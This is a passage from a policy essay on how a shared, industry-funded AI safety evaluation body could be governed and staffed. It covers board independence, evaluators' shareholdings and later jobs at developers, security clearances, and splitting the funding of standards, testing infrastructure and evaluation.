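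In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board of a shared body could also have formal control but be powerless if the body's staff or funders could close it by leaving.

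SAFA's planners have already had to consider conflicts of interest. 李 reports that candidates for scientific adviser include Barnes and Paul Christiano, although the planners hadn't approached everyone on their list. Christiano advises CAISI, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and led the research centre where METR began. Few people know more about the subject, but FINRA's test of independence would probably bar him from serving as a public governor while he remained affiliated with OpenAI. Appointing him as an adviser without a vote would do less harm, especially if he took no part in decisions about OpenAI.

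### Staff who come from developers

METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Joe Benton, who had just come from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from DeepMind. People who have worked inside a developer know which logs exist and which explanations sound wrong, but they may find it harder to accuse former colleagues of carelessness and may still own shares in the company.

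Shares are a worse problem for a shared body than for a company's own auditor. An evaluator with $3 million in Anthropic shares would lose $150,000 if a bad report lowered their value by 5%. She could also gain from a bad report about OpenAI, so keeping her off evaluations of Anthropic wouldn't remove the conflict. She would have to sell, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. The body could require member companies to buy back their shares from anyone it hires, at the price of the company's latest share sale. Federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can often postpone the tax on their gains. A private body's staff couldn't, so the body might need to contribute towards the tax.

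The prospect of a future job can also affect an evaluator's judgement, although studies of other fields disagree about how. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. But in 2016 Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join. AI evaluators are more like the credit analysts, because their most likely next employers are the developers they assess. A waiting period before staff can join a developer would reduce the temptation, but the body would have to pay them during it or accept that some people won't apply.

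Pay is a problem even without these restrictions. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI laboratories, but much of a developer's offer consists of shares, which a nonprofit can't match. Thomas hopes a professional identity would help. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and the body could require those who sign off on evaluations to hold its licence. The officers would meet as a committee and could warn the body's board directly about new risks. An officer who signed a false statement could lose the licence. This would give the body some influence over a developer's employees without control over its budget, although the licence would be worth little unless other employers wanted it.

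Security clearances narrow the choice of staff further. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. In the United States, a private organisation also needs a government agency to sponsor its staff, so SAFA couldn't clear anyone by itself. An administration that disliked its findings could delay or refuse clearances. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns that a body with too many secrets could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without the agencies' protections. Keeping classified tests in a small unit would let the body hire foreign nationals for everything else and continue most of its work if the government withdrew a clearance.

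### Paying for standards, equipment and evaluation separately

The Council on Foreign Relations authors include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI adviser. They would divide a shared body's work into three functions, with separate organisations and separate funding from the beginning:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for these.
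- Infrastructure means the shared equipment and software for testing. Industry should pay for this, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association that already runs common AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation means running the tests and judging the results. Any qualified evaluator could use the common infrastructure.

Limiting industry's money to computing would put it where it can do the most good and the least harm. A developer that pays for an evaluator's computers has no obvious way to change the pass mark, and an evaluator with its own computers depends less on a developer's free credits.

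But test software can affect scores. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so engineers employed by industry could influence a result without changing the standard. The organisation that writes the specifications should therefore have to approve any software change that could affect a score. The code should be public except where secrecy is necessary, so that outsiders can look for changes that favour one company.

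Neutral money is also hard to find, because much of American philanthropy comes from technology fortunes. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, made his money as Google's chief executive. A sensible rule would be based on a donor's current interests and ability to set conditions, because judging donors by the origin of every dollar would disqualify almost all of them.

### Whether only industry can pay

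Supporters of an industry-funded body argue that nobody else has enough money or expertise. Thomas contends that a self-regulatory organisation can hire at market rates and use insiders' knowledge to write rules faster than an agency. Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom, but he notes that it doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million. ETV Bharat reported that the industry has doubts about CAISI's expertise and funding, which supports his case. Industry also has a respectable record of paying for its own inspection. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

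A budget of $200 million a year, large for an evaluator, would be trivial for the US government. Even if industry has to pay, developers don't have to choose the evaluators or decide each year whether to keep funding them. A levy or a binding multi-year contribution would provide the same money and give developers less control.

The argument about expertise is stronger, because a legislature can't use taxes to create experienced AI engineers. A shared body will need people who have recently trained frontier models, and nearly all of them work for developers. Thomas would let companies lend employees to the committees that draft technical rules, while permanent staff would answer to the board. Testing could be divided in the same way. Engineers on loan could help design tests and explain how a developer's systems work, but only people who own no shares in any developer and have no job at one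 to return to should decide whether a model has passed.
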